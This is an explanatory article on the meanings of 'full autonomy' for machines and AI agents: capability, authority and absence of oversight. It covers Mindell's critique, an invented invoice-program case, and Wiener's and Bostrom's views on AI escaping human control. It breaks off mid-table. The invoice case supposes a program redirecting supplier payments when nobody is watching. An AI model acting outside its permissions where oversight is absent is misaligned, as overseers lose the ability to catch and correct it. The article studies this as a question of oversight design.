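# What "full autonomy" means for machines: capability, authority and absence of oversight

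## What are the three meanings of "full autonomy"?

In engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), an autonomous machine carries out a task without a person operating it. Examples include thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, spacecraft, driverless cars and, more recently, AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. "Full" autonomy is the extreme case, and whether any machine has reached it is disputed. The historian of technology David Mindell calls it a myth, while others warn of autonomous AI that could escape human control. People disagree partly because they use the phrase for three different conditions.

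*Capability* is what a machine can do without human help, at a stated reliability and in stated conditions. *Authority* is the set of decisions the machine may carry out without prior approval. *Absence of oversight* means that nobody can see the machine's actions, or nobody can stop them in time.

Published definitions often combine these meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a rating scale whose top level, "full autonomy", describes a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This definition combines the system's capability with the absence of oversight, which depends on the people around it. They could start or stop watching the system without changing what it can do.

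### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self (*autos*) and law (*nomos*). Literally, an autonomous thing lives under its own laws, a description that fits a city or province better than a machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish two senses the word has since acquired in everyday use. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as with an autonomous region. Neither implies the other, since a prisoner may be able to look after himself and a self-governing province may depend on subsidies.

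*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer that can perform every part of a task but starts only when a person requests and approves the action. This computer is fully autonomous if autonomy means self-sufficiency, but has no autonomy if it means self-directedness.

Self-sufficiency means the same thing as capability, and self-directedness is close to authority. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper from the same group, describes self-sufficiency as the descriptive dimension of autonomy and self-directedness as the prescriptive one, and illustrates the difference with the history of drones. Engineers first had to make the aircraft able to fly stably and follow a route. Only then did the question become what an operator was willing to let the aircraft do, which can't be learned by inspecting the aircraft.

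Bradshaw and colleagues cite researchers who still read the Greek more strictly and call a machine autonomous only if it generates its own goals. This could be a fourth meaning of full autonomy, and it is hard to satisfy. A thermostat that runs a house all winter would not qualify, because somebody else chose the temperature.

Bradshaw and colleagues plot their two senses of autonomy on a chart, with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical, and name the problem a designer faces in each corner. A machine low on both is a burden because people have to direct nearly everything it does. Giving a machine a lot of freedom when it has little competence is over-trust, and giving a highly competent machine little freedom is under-reliance. On this view, designers should give a machine more freedom as its competence grows.

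Bradshaw and colleagues give the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. NASA never fully used the rovers' capabilities for autonomous action. A failure would have been very costly, so a sizeable team of engineers managed the vehicles closely. Leaving some of a machine's capability unused may well be the right policy when nobody can reach it for repairs, although the term "under-reliance" implies a mistake, and Bradshaw and colleagues treat over-trust as the reverse of the same error. Either way, the example shows that capability and authority are distinct, because the rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to, and NASA could have narrowed that gap just by deciding to allow more.

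Companies now make similar decisions about AI agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at the oil company ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it at the fourth of five levels of capability because it can plan and complete open-ended work when given a goal. They deploy it at the third of five levels of permission, where a supervisor approves the consequential steps, because a badly judged repair can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. They compare the agent to an employee who is fully capable of a task but must still seek approval. In their framework, a system's capability caps the permission it can receive. That is a sensible rule for a company, but people can break it by giving a machine more permission than its capability justifies, which puts the machine in the over-trust corner.

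### Seeing and stopping

The top right corner of the chart, where a machine is both competent and free, is labeled "not well understood". The people working with such a machine cannot tell what it is doing, even though its freedom matches its competence. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow a phrase from their co-author David Woods, "strong silent automation", for machines that give operators no signals from which to predict and control them. They add that a machine that does not respond to human direction when something goes wrong is more frustrating still, or dangerous.

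Those two complaints, about seeing and about stopping, concern the third meaning of full autonomy, the absence of oversight. Bradshaw and colleagues treat them as teamwork problems, not as a separate axis of autonomy, but other researchers make them central to the concept. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition of autonomy in human-robot interaction is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator.

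One experiment gives some evidence that visibility is separate from competence and freedom. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired each of 24 students with a software agent in a simulated building of nine rooms. Each pair had to deliver coloured blocks in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes and varied how much it did on a single command, from one step, such as entering a room or picking up a block, to the whole task.

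As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to work with, but they also reported less awareness of what it was doing and would do next. Of the ten boxes that went astray across the experiment, five did so in the condition with the most autonomy, where the agent also blocked the student's way most often. Finishing times did not differ significantly. A faultless agent that was free to act on its own was therefore still hard for its partner to follow. However, the researchers had deliberately removed every message from the agent except notice that a task was complete, so the experiment could not show whether competence and freedom necessarily reduce a partner's awareness.

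Oversight requires more than a screen and a button. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer. Two are epistemic access, or knowing that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it, and causal power, or having such an action available. The other two are self-control and the intention to do the job, so a guard asleep beside a working stop button is not providing oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an intervention must be available and viable in the situation, given its cost, the effort it takes and the urgency.

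Designers can easily overlook the part of oversight that involves stopping the machine. In a 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues noted that a well-known automation scale from 1978 includes a level at which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the scale's list of functions contains no stop function. Distance can also keep people from stopping a machine. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct unmanned spacecraft without people in the loop because commands took so long to make the round trip from Earth that even a controller who read every line of telemetry could intervene too late.

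### A notation

Four sets of actions keep the meanings apart. For a particular machine at a particular time, let

- T be the actions that the task needs,
- C the actions that the machine can do reliably without help, in stated conditions,
- A the actions that it may take without asking anyone first,
- M the actions that people can see, and can stop or correct in time.

"Fully autonomous" then makes one of three claims:

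- capability: T ⊆ C, meaning that every action in T is also in C;
- authority: T ⊆ A, meaning that every action in T is also in A;
- absence of oversight: T ∩ M = ∅, meaning that T and M have no action in common.

All three meanings depend on the task, T, so nobody can check a claim of full autonomy that doesn't state the task. Johnson and colleagues point out that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Some entrants in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, so they failed the contest's task but would have passed if the task had been to follow an empty road. If T is broad enough, nothing passes. Bradshaw and colleagues write that full autonomy is "barely possible", partly because no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation.

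C depends on conditions as well as skill. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that knows how to fetch a can of soda from the refrigerator but may lack the battery charge to get there, or the speed to do it within 30 seconds. An action is in M only if people can both see it and stop it. The test for absence of oversight requires every action in T to be outside M, though in practice a single such action may be enough to do serious harm.

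Some actions lie in C but outside both A and M. The machine can do them, but it has no permission to, and nobody could catch it in time. These actions may be unrelated to its task, since most capable machines can do many things that their work never calls for. If a technical lock enforces the prohibition, for instance by requiring a password the machine lacks, the machine cannot do the action under those conditions, so the action is no longer in C. Without a lock, only the machine's own compliance with the rule prevents the action.

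Organisations routinely let employees work unwatched, because an unwatched employee still has a conscience, a reputation and a job to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that such safeguards do not carry over directly to software, which does not inherently have professional responsibility or respond to career incentives. A rule that works tolerably well for unwatched staff may therefore work less well for an unwatched program.

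### A constructed example: the invoice program

The following case is invented. A company uses a program to pay its suppliers, and the task needs five actions:

1. read an invoice;
2. match it to an order;
3. pay a bill of up to €1,000;
4. pay a larger bill;
5. change the bank account on record for a supplier.

So T = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. In tests on the company's ordinary invoices, the program gets each action right 999 times in 1,000. The company accepts that as reliable, so C contains all five. The company sets the program's limits in written instructions and has no technical controls to enforce them. Nobody changes the software from January to May.

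In January the program may read and match invoices on its own, but must ask a clerk before each payment and each change of account. The clerk sees every action on a screen and can cancel it, because the bank holds payments until the evening. In February the finance director, pleased with the results, lets the program do all five things without asking, while the clerk keeps watching. In March the clerk leaves and nobody else watches the screen.

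After an auditor objects in April, the director withdraws permission for larger payments and changes of account, but still nobody watches the screen. A new clerk arrives in May, but the bank has switched to instant payment, so the clerk can watch payments but not stop them.

| Month | A (may do unasked) | M (people can see and stop) | Can it do the whole task? | May it do the whole task unasked? | Is the whole task beyond oversight? |
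|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | No | No |
| February | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| March | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| April | 1, 2, 3 | none | Yes | No | Yes |
| May | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | Yes | No | No |

The program is fully autonomous in every month if the term means capability, in February and March if it means authority, and in March and April if it means absence of oversight.

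April is the most worrying month, even though the program had permission for everything in February and its formal permissions are now narrower. In February, a clerk could have cancelled a mistaken payment. In April, actions 4 and 5 are in C but in neither A nor M, so if the program redirected a supplier's payments to another account, the company would learn of it when the supplier complained. Requiring the program to ask first lets people intervene only if it does ask.

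The strict test misses a problem in May. The clerk can still stop three of the five actions, so the task as a whole is subject to oversight, but the payments cannot be recalled. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether a person must approve an action depends on how designers set up the system, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. The director can change an approval rule in an afternoon, but that does not make an instant transfer easier to reverse.

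Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar comparison in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They hold an agent's model, tools, surroundings and assignment fixed and describe five ways of deploying it, from a user who directs all the work to a user who only observes. They conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and the invoice program supports this conclusion. But they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they count everything from direct control to light supervision as involvement. By that definition, dropping the clerk's approval in February and dropping the clerk in March both increase autonomy. The two changes differ for the company because only the second removes its chance to catch an error.

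### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and each has a familiar example. The table includes people as well as machines because the questions apply equally to both. The answers depend heavily on the task. A landmine can explode underfoot but cannot strike soldiers while sparing everyone else, and its entry in the table is based on that harder task.

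The number of yeses is a poor measure of danger. The thermostat has three and the landmine has two, but the thermostat is the most harmless entry because it does its one job well and little can go wrong in an empty cottage.

| Can it do the whole task unaided? | May it do so unasked? | Is it beyond oversight? | An everyday instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A thermostat that heats an empty holiday cottage |
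| Yes | Yes | No | A robot vacuum cleaner at work while its owner sits in the room |
| Yes | No | Yes | A night clerk who knows how to issue refunds, has orders to ring the manager first, and works at a till that nobody checks |
| Yes | No | No | A trainee surgeon who has mastered an operation but needs the consultant's consent to begin, with the consultant at the table |
| No | Yes | Yes | A landmine, where the task is to strike soldiers and spare everyone else |
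| No | Yes | No | A learner driver who steers without asking, next to an instructor with a second brake pedal |
| No | No | Yes | A toddler alone in the kitchen with orders not to touch the stove, where the task is to cook |
| No | No | No | An apprentice in the first week at a lathe, who has to ask before switching it on, while the foreman stands by |

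## What do historians deny when they call full autonomy a myth?

David Mindell, a historian and electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the case against full autonomy in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He had by then worked on deep-sea robots for 25 years, and he also flies planes and has helped build aircraft that fly themselves. He argues that machines are "not inhuman", and says he is not claiming that they lack intelligence or always will.

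When Mindell calls full autonomy a myth, he is making several claims, and one could be false even if the others are true. Some are about what machines can do and others are about what people allow them to do. At least one is true almost by definition.

### Three myths and a wrapper

Mindell opens the book with the crash of Air France flight 447. In June 2009, high above the Atlantic, ice clogged the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The computers flying the plane disconnected, leaving two surprised pilots to fly it by hand, which they had not done recently at that height. They lost control, and more than two hundred people died.

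Nearly two years later, a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution found the wreck with three torpedo-shaped robots that engineers call autonomous underwater vehicles. Two searched the seafloor while the third spent three hours on the ship, where engineers copied its data, charged its batteries and loaded a new search plan. Twelve engineers worked in twelve-hour shifts. After five days of looking at sonar images of rock and smooth seabed, they noticed a field of fragments and sent the robots back to photograph it.

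The robots steered themselves along the bottom, but people chose where they searched, kept them running and worked out what the echoes meant. Mindell calls these people the "wrapper of human control" and writes that we can always find one around an apparently autonomous system.

He uses the idea of the wrapper to dispute three beliefs about robots. The first, which he calls the myth of linear progress, is that technology moves from machines with people inside, to machines that people steer from a distance, to machines that operate without people. He attributes it to the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and "the technology itself" were pushing humans out of the loop. Mindell replies that the three types of vehicle develop together. He said in a 2015 talk at Google that the Woods Hole family tree of undersea vehicles starts with a crewed submarine and has at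 its top hybrids that are sometimes remote and sometimes autonomous.

The myth of replacement is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell writes that railways began as a substitute for horses but did that job very poorly, and proved their value when people found new uses for them. In his account, automation usually changes a person's task and often makes it more complex.

The last myth is that of full autonomy, the "utopian idea" that robots can operate entirely on their own, now or in the future. Mindell grants that machines act by themselves for certain periods, but he denies that this removes people from the work. In support, he quotes a statement by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that there are no fully autonomous systems.

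### Apollo 11 and the "perfect five"

Mindell's alternative to full autonomy is a machine whose independence people can adjust as the situation requires. He calls this the "perfect five", after a ten-point scale that runs from manual control to full automation and derives from the work of his MIT colleague Tom Sheridan. He thinks a five is harder to build than a ten, and his favourite example is the first Moon landing.

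At Google, Mindell explained that Neil Armstrong never switched off the computer during the moon landing, although legend says he did so at the last minute and landed by hand to avoid a crater. Armstrong switched out of a highly automated mode, in which he could move the landing target around like a cursor. In the new mode, the computer held the spacecraft's attitude (its tilt and heading) while he adjusted the attitude with his right hand and the rate of descent with a switch in his left. The computer still turned his commands into control of the craft. Mindell compares this to how pilots fly a modern Airbus.

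After the switch, the computer had the same capabilities but less authority, because it made fewer of the decisions. Mindell himself blurs this distinction in the book's conclusion, which he read aloud at the end of the same talk. He describes Armstrong as "turning off the automation", repeating the legend he had corrected half an hour earlier.

The engineers had once imagined a control panel with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. But the Americans used their digital computer to give the astronauts finer control, while the Soviet spacecraft of the period, which had less advanced analog computers, left their crews less to do. Mindell concludes that better technology need not mean more automation. This is a good counterexample to the idea that it always does, but one case can't show what usually happens.

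### Sorting the claims

An episode of the podcast Founders and Funders about Mindell's work is titled *Why Robots Can't (And Shouldn't!) Be Fully Autonomous*. The producers presumably chose the wording, but Mindell himself makes both kinds of claim, along with several others.

| Mindell's claim | Meaning of full autonomy at issue | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine independent of human direction is useless | Authority and the origin of goals | Hardly any could |
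| Engineers solved unmanned flight from take-off to landing twenty years earlier | Capability, which he concedes | Aircraft that could not do it, even in an empty sky |
| In the field, people have "reined in the autonomy" | Authority, as a matter of history | Machines that gained freedom when they left the laboratory |
| Software that can replace human judgement on the road is a long way off | Capability, which he denies | Cars that cope with ordinary streets and have no driver |
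| People should be present where lives are at stake | Oversight, as a recommendation | Better safety records without them |

### The useless machine

Mindell writes that a machine which operates "entirely independently of human direction is a useless machine". A useful machine serves somebody's purpose, and a machine that serves somebody's purpose has nearly always had directions from somebody. Something can be useful without direction, as when a stray cat keeps a barn free of mice. But engineers build machines to serve a purpose, so in practice Mindell's claim is true by definition and doesn't depend on evidence about robots.

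It also leaves open whether such a machine could exist. In his talk, Mindell counted landmines as autonomous weapons. Nobody directs a forgotten minefield or has any use for it, but it can still kill people.

The wrapper is more interesting, but its meaning depends on who counts as part of it. Mindell includes designers and programmers, who in his view remain present inside a machine years after they finished the code. He writes that even software that acts unpredictably does so within limits its creators imposed. On this broad reading, everything people build has a wrapper, including the forgotten mine, and no discovery could show otherwise. Mindell's working definition of autonomy begins with the words "a human-designed means", so a machine without human designers could not be autonomous in his sense.

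On a narrower reading, the wrapper consists of people directing the machine while it works. Evidence could refute that claim, and for short periods it does. Mindell himself writes that undersea robots are sometimes fully out of touch with the ship. During those hours nobody can see what the robot is doing or stop it, so it meets the third test of full autonomy, the absence of oversight, for that part of the job. Mindell's point is that the robot is only worth having because of the people who launch it beforehand and read its data afterwards.

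He knows that timing matters. He wants people to ask of any machine who its humans are, where they are, what they are doing and *when*, and he compares operating an automated system to "cooperating with a ghost". But a programmer who left the company five years ago may have shaped everything a machine does and still be unable to correct it today. Finding the wrapper in the broad sense therefore doesn't show whether anyone is exercising oversight.

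The two readings also explain an apparent contradiction. In his book, Mindell approvingly cites a report's claim that full autonomy, meaning machines that require no human input, "will always be out of reach". But when a listener at Google asked whether the perfect five would still apply in twenty years, he said it would, then added, "I could be proven wrong." He was right to add this if human input means somebody stepping in while the machine works, but he can't be proven wrong if it includes having designed the machine.

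### What he concedes about capability

Mindell calls full autonomy a myth, but he accepts that some machines can do a whole job unaided. Speaking of aircraft that take off, find a way around bad weather and land by themselves, he told IEEE Spectrum in 2015, "We solved that 20 years ago." If full autonomy means capability and the task is a flight through empty sky, then by his account it has existed since the 1990s.

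But Mindell immediately adds that engineers have "barely begun to solve" the problem of flying from a busy airport, through shared airspace and over people's houses. In the notation of the previous section, T is the same flight in both cases, but it lies inside C only when the sky is empty. Test flights could refute either claim. The claim about busy airspace matters more to Mindell, because he thinks most autonomous systems have to work close to people to be worth their cost.

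The space shuttle shows how hard it can be to learn about capability from history. NASA paid for a system that could land the shuttle automatically, but the pilots disliked the idea, and according to Mindell nobody ever used the system or could even test it. The commander flew by joystick, following cues from the automatic landing system on a transparent display. The shuttle's record therefore shows what its pilots would permit, but not how well the system would have landed the shuttle by itself.

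### Reining in the autonomy

Mindell's best-supported claim is historical. Whatever robots may do in a laboratory, he writes, people tend to add approvals and interventions as the machines get closer to human lives and valuable resources. This claim is mainly about authority and partly about oversight. A critic could refute it by finding enough machines that engineers controlled closely during testing and then let work freely.

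Several of Mindell's cases fit the pattern. He told Robohub in *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) that the US Air Force's Predator drone began as a vision of a fully autonomous aircraft. In *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an excerpt from the book, he reports that each combat patrol of four aircraft, which can watch a target around the clock, takes more than 150 people to operate. With that many people involved, the aircraft is not "unmanned" in any ordinary sense. The staffing is weaker evidence about authority, because a machine that needs a large staff can still decide a great deal for itself.

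A cargo helicopter is a better example, because the people near it asked for the change. With Mindell's help, Aurora Flight Sciences built a full-size helicopter that could scan the ground with a laser, choose a landing spot and deliver supplies without a pilot. The US Marines who would be waiting for the supplies were horrified when the team described the plan, because a ten-ton machine would fly toward them at 100 knots and choose its own landing spot. So the team kept all of the helicopter's capabilities but gave the person on the ground a few simple commands, such as go away, circle or choose another spot, which that person could learn in 15 minutes.

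In other cases the reasons are mixed. James Kinsey, an engineer at Woods Hole, wanted undersea robots to detect faint traces of hot water from seafloor vents and follow them to the source. He came to doubt the plan partly because the robots would need a lot of context they might not have, which is a limit on capability. He also worried about oversight, because if a robot wandered off to the southwest, the people watching could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or made a decision. These doubts led to less authority for the machine, but better sensors might resolve the doubt about capability, and a clearer display might resolve the one about oversight.

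MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015) reports Mindell's account that fully automated submersibles lost some of their appeal once engineers found better ways to communicate with vehicles underwater. Robots have to make their own decisions when nobody can reach them, but they often work better with a little human advice when it is available. This history suggests that robots will have more autonomy wherever the communications link is slow, expensive or easy to jam.

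### How he chose his cases

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that the book has 30 to 40 examples, "and in every one, autonomy gets tempered by human judgment and experience". That result depends on how he chose the examples. He draws them from the deep sea, spaceflight, and civil and military aviation, where, he explains, people could not survive unaided and so adopted robots decades before anyone else. He says the relations between people and machines show up there in a concentrated form. That makes the cases useful for studying those relations, but not necessarily a fair sample of machines.

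For one thing, the machines are expensive. Jason, the undersea robot on which Mindell worked, had a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger, and its control room had space for a chief scientist and ten or twenty others. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, another excerpt, Mindell quotes a Jason pilot who compared the work to an arcade game that takes thousand-dollar bills every few minutes. At such prices a few more salaries hardly matter, but they would for a cheap machine such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Kinsey likewise said that people like to know where their stuff is, especially when they have paid a lot for it.

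Jason is also an odd example to use for the claim that people rein in autonomy, because Mindell describes it as having had "very little resembling autonomy" in the first place. It had little computing power on board, and most of the processing happened on the ship. Jason does show that remote control can be superb.

In some of these environments, delay also does little harm. The Space Review's 2015 review of the book recounts a complaint by Steve Squyres, the lead scientist of the Mars Exploration Rovers, that the rovers take years to do what a geologist in the field could do in days. This doesn't trouble Mindell, since nothing in Martian geology requires speed. He is right about Mars, where a team on Earth has time to discuss the rocks, but the rovers are poor evidence about how much human approval a car could use, because a car has to respond at once when a pedestrian steps off a kerb.

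Astronauts and test pilots have skills, prestige and a say in the design, and they have their own reasons for wanting to stay in charge. Mindell half acknowledged this when he was asked at Google about armed robots. He guessed that the American military would keep human approval for weapons partly because its professionals were asking what would be left for them to do. If that motive is common, some of the limits on autonomy reflect the operators' status, and similar limits may not apply to the machines used alongside warehouse staff or taxi drivers, who have less power to refuse.

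Everyday life also offers counterexamples. Lifts once had attendants, but passengers now press a button and think no more about it, although lives are at stake on every ride. Antilock brakes pump themselves many times a second without anyone's approval. Mindell mentions the brakes in his talk and says that drivers still manage such features in a sense. Drivers do decide when to brake, but they don't control how the brakes pump. His examples show that machines often come under more human control as they move from the laboratory to the field, but not how often this happens.

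### The forecast about cars

Mindell applied all this to driverless cars. He told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would find niches such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for the elderly, where conditions are well controlled and change little. Elsewhere, he said, people constantly make small, unnoticed corrections that prevent accidents, and software that could do the same was "a long way" off. He also predicted, according to MIT News, that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful, for social as well as technical reasons.

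He argued that a fully autonomous car would require engineers to have understood the driving task completely before the trip begins. He found that one of the early driverless cars that raced in the DARPA Grand Challenge had a settings file of 1,300 lines, each with a number that a person had chosen. Since nobody can foresee everything, he reasoned, the person in the car will sometimes know something useful that the designers didn't.

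In 2025 and 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried paying passengers through several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Researchers have begun to study its cars as ordinary traffic. MIT News reports a finding that Waymo's cars, like taxis with human drivers, are on the road more than the average private car, which could become a problem as fleets grow.

This contradicts the forecast about niches, because a city centre is neither well controlled nor unchanging, and software now does the driving there, including the small corrections. The phrase "a long way" was too vague to be contradicted as clearly, since ten years may count as a long way. The prediction about which model would be most successful remains open, because most people still drive their own cars, often with some automated help.

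The taxis confirm what Mindell says about the wrapper. Companies decide which streets the cars may use, and crews clean and charge them. When a car can't resolve a situation, a remote helper can advise it. If the task is every trip in every situation, the need for helpers shows that capability still falls short. But the helpers provide only limited oversight. They can advise a car that has stopped at a confusing roadblock but can't prevent a collision that develops in half a second, so the driving in those moments lies outside M, the set of actions that people can see and stop in time.

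### A person on board

Mindell recommends that people stay involved where machines could kill someone. Everything we know about dangerous machines under complex software, he told IEEE Spectrum, "says we still want people there to mitigate the risks to human life". His main reason is that people make these systems safer. Evidence alone can't refute a recommendation, but it can undermine the reason for it.

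His best evidence comes from airliners. Commercial flying is extremely safe, and he credits the pilots, who keep catching small errors by the machines and by air traffic controllers. However, every airliner has pilots, so there is no pilotless fleet to compare them with.

Google drew the opposite conclusion from its early cars. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, reviewing the book for *Nature* in 2015, recalls the company's announcement that the least reliable component of its autonomous cars was the human driver trying to take over. Google responded by removing the steering wheel. Mindell thinks this was a mistake, but the company had noticed a real problem, which also occurred on flight 447. Two trained pilots were at the controls, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back. They had the power to save the plane, but in the confusion they did not understand what it was doing, and a person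 in that state adds little oversight.

Flight 447 also complicates Mindell's argument, because the first story in his book against full autonomy concerns a machine that had too little authority for one crucial minute. He writes that the computers could have kept flying without the airspeed data, but disconnected because their programmers had ruled that out. At Google he added that they could have held the plane steady for quite a while, or taken it down to a safer height, while the crew worked out what was happening. Mindell sensibly answers that engineers should design the handover better, giving the machine more authority when people are startled and less when they are ready.

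In 2015 he could fairly ask who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer than a human driver. Driverless taxis are now on the road, so we can answer that question by comparing their crash rates per mile with those of human drivers on similar streets and in similar weather. Even if the taxis were clearly safer, that would not settle his whole case, because part of it rests on values other than safety. He finds collaboration with machines more humane. He also thinks that people dislike handing over something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation", and that when a car has to trade speed against safety, its owner should make the choice, not a committee behind closed doors.

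### Mindell on AI since 2015

Mindell has softened his tone since the book but kept his argument. In 2017 he told Robohub that the history of technology "does not predict the future" but does reveal recurring patterns, including the reining in of autonomy. More recently, the podcast Deployed summarised his view that industrial change takes about 30 years and that the real problem with automation is too few robots, not too many.

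His fullest recent remarks on AI come from an interview he recorded in May 2025 for Soonish (2025), a podcast about technology and the future. He said that AI had not yet mastered the physical world and that its use in flying planes was at a very early stage, because engineers don't know how to validate it for safety. American regulators had certified no autonomous aircraft larger than a drone. He didn't call any of this impossible, and he hoped for breakthroughs in validation. This position is more careful than the one about software and judgement on the road. It concerns what anyone can prove about a machine's capability, and regulators want that proof before they grant authority.

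He cited driverless cars, some 15 years into their development, as a sign that progress is slower "when it comes to stuff that can kill you". But he also said that software has always changed much faster than machinery. That limits how much we can learn about AI agents from his history, since nearly all his examples are vehicles that move through water, air or space, where a mistake can sink a robot or kill a crew. A program that writes code or sends emails faces fewer of the obstacles that slowed those vehicles down.

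Mindell also called AI "still a very human technology". He explained that models learn from records of human behaviour, and that people make many decisions about how to build, weight and deploy them. He wants those decisions disclosed so that the public can argue about them. In its broad sense, the wrapper also includes the people whose words and actions became training data. They helped make the model what it is, but most of them don't know it exists, and none of them can stop it.

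## What do AI-risk writers claim when they warn of autonomous machines?

AI-risk writers argue that advanced AI could escape human control and do very large harm. Few of their arguments assume a machine that nobody built, uses or owns, so Mindell's wrapper of human control doesn't refute most of them. In their usual scenarios, engineers design the machine, a company or government runs it for some purpose, and the law treats it as somebody's property. The people involved are still present when things go wrong, but they can't correct the machine in time or have lost the means to correct it.

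### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (1960). He rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He also thought it was dangerous to conclude from this belief, as people did, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

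Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed records of earlier games and adjusted how much weight it gave to features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is an odd description of a program that could only move pieces on a board and that IBM could switch off at any time, even if its programmer could no longer predict its moves. Wiener moves from a claim about capability to one about oversight.

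Norbert Wiener's better argument is that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not as quickly as the machine acts. Their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to avoid it. Such a driver crashes despite having working brakes and every right to stop the car.

Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless without information about its effects. He contrasted paralysis, in which a patient can't move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient falls over because the body sends no signals about its position. The owner of an automated bottle factory could be like the second patient. If he has programmed it for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six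 months earlier. He has the authority to halt the factory, presumably knows how, and has plenty of time to do it. Wiener mostly blamed the speed of machines, but this example shows that a slow machine can also run without oversight if nobody monitors the results.

The factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener feared the same of machines that might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train them on war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the nation. In both cases people supply the goal, and the danger is that they state it badly and can't correct it afterwards.

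Wiener added a bleaker argument from slavery. Owners want slaves to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He offered no evidence about Roman households, but the example describes a master who has all the legal authority and still does what his slave wants.

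Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into a machine comes out. In his view, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

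Samuel denied that machines originate their own goals, whereas Wiener worried mainly about the absence of oversight. Both could be right about the bottle factory, where every intention comes from the owner, who still goes bankrupt. But Wiener gave Samuel reason to reply as he did, because Wiener also made machines sound as if they had a will. He wrote of the "dominance of the machine" and took seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

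They also meant different things by "put in". Samuel had put a method of learning into his program, but not the particular moves that beat him. His subsidiary intentions raise the same difficulty, since a programmer may have supplied the rules for deriving them without foreseeing what they would be. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later based a warning about a chess robot on this point.

Samuel remained unworried, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later commented on Wiener's work, referring to his "later obsession with the dangers of automation" and guessing that it would have grown if Wiener had seen how many human tasks computers had since taken over. Taking over those tasks showed that computers had become more capable, but not whether people would be able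 to stop the machines.

AI-risk writers now count Norbert Wiener among their predecessors. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to the strong overlap between his article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The passages it quotes are about badly chosen purposes, and the danger in their examples of a war game and an enchanted broom doesn't depend on either having a will of its own.

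### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Samuel had insisted that a machine is not a genie. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "genie" to name one of four forms that a machine much more intelligent than people might take. Bostrom calls these forms "castes", according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. They differ mainly in what people authorise the machine to do.

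| Type | What it may do | When people can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answer questions | Before they act on an answer |
| Genie | Carry out a command, then wait for the next | Between commands |
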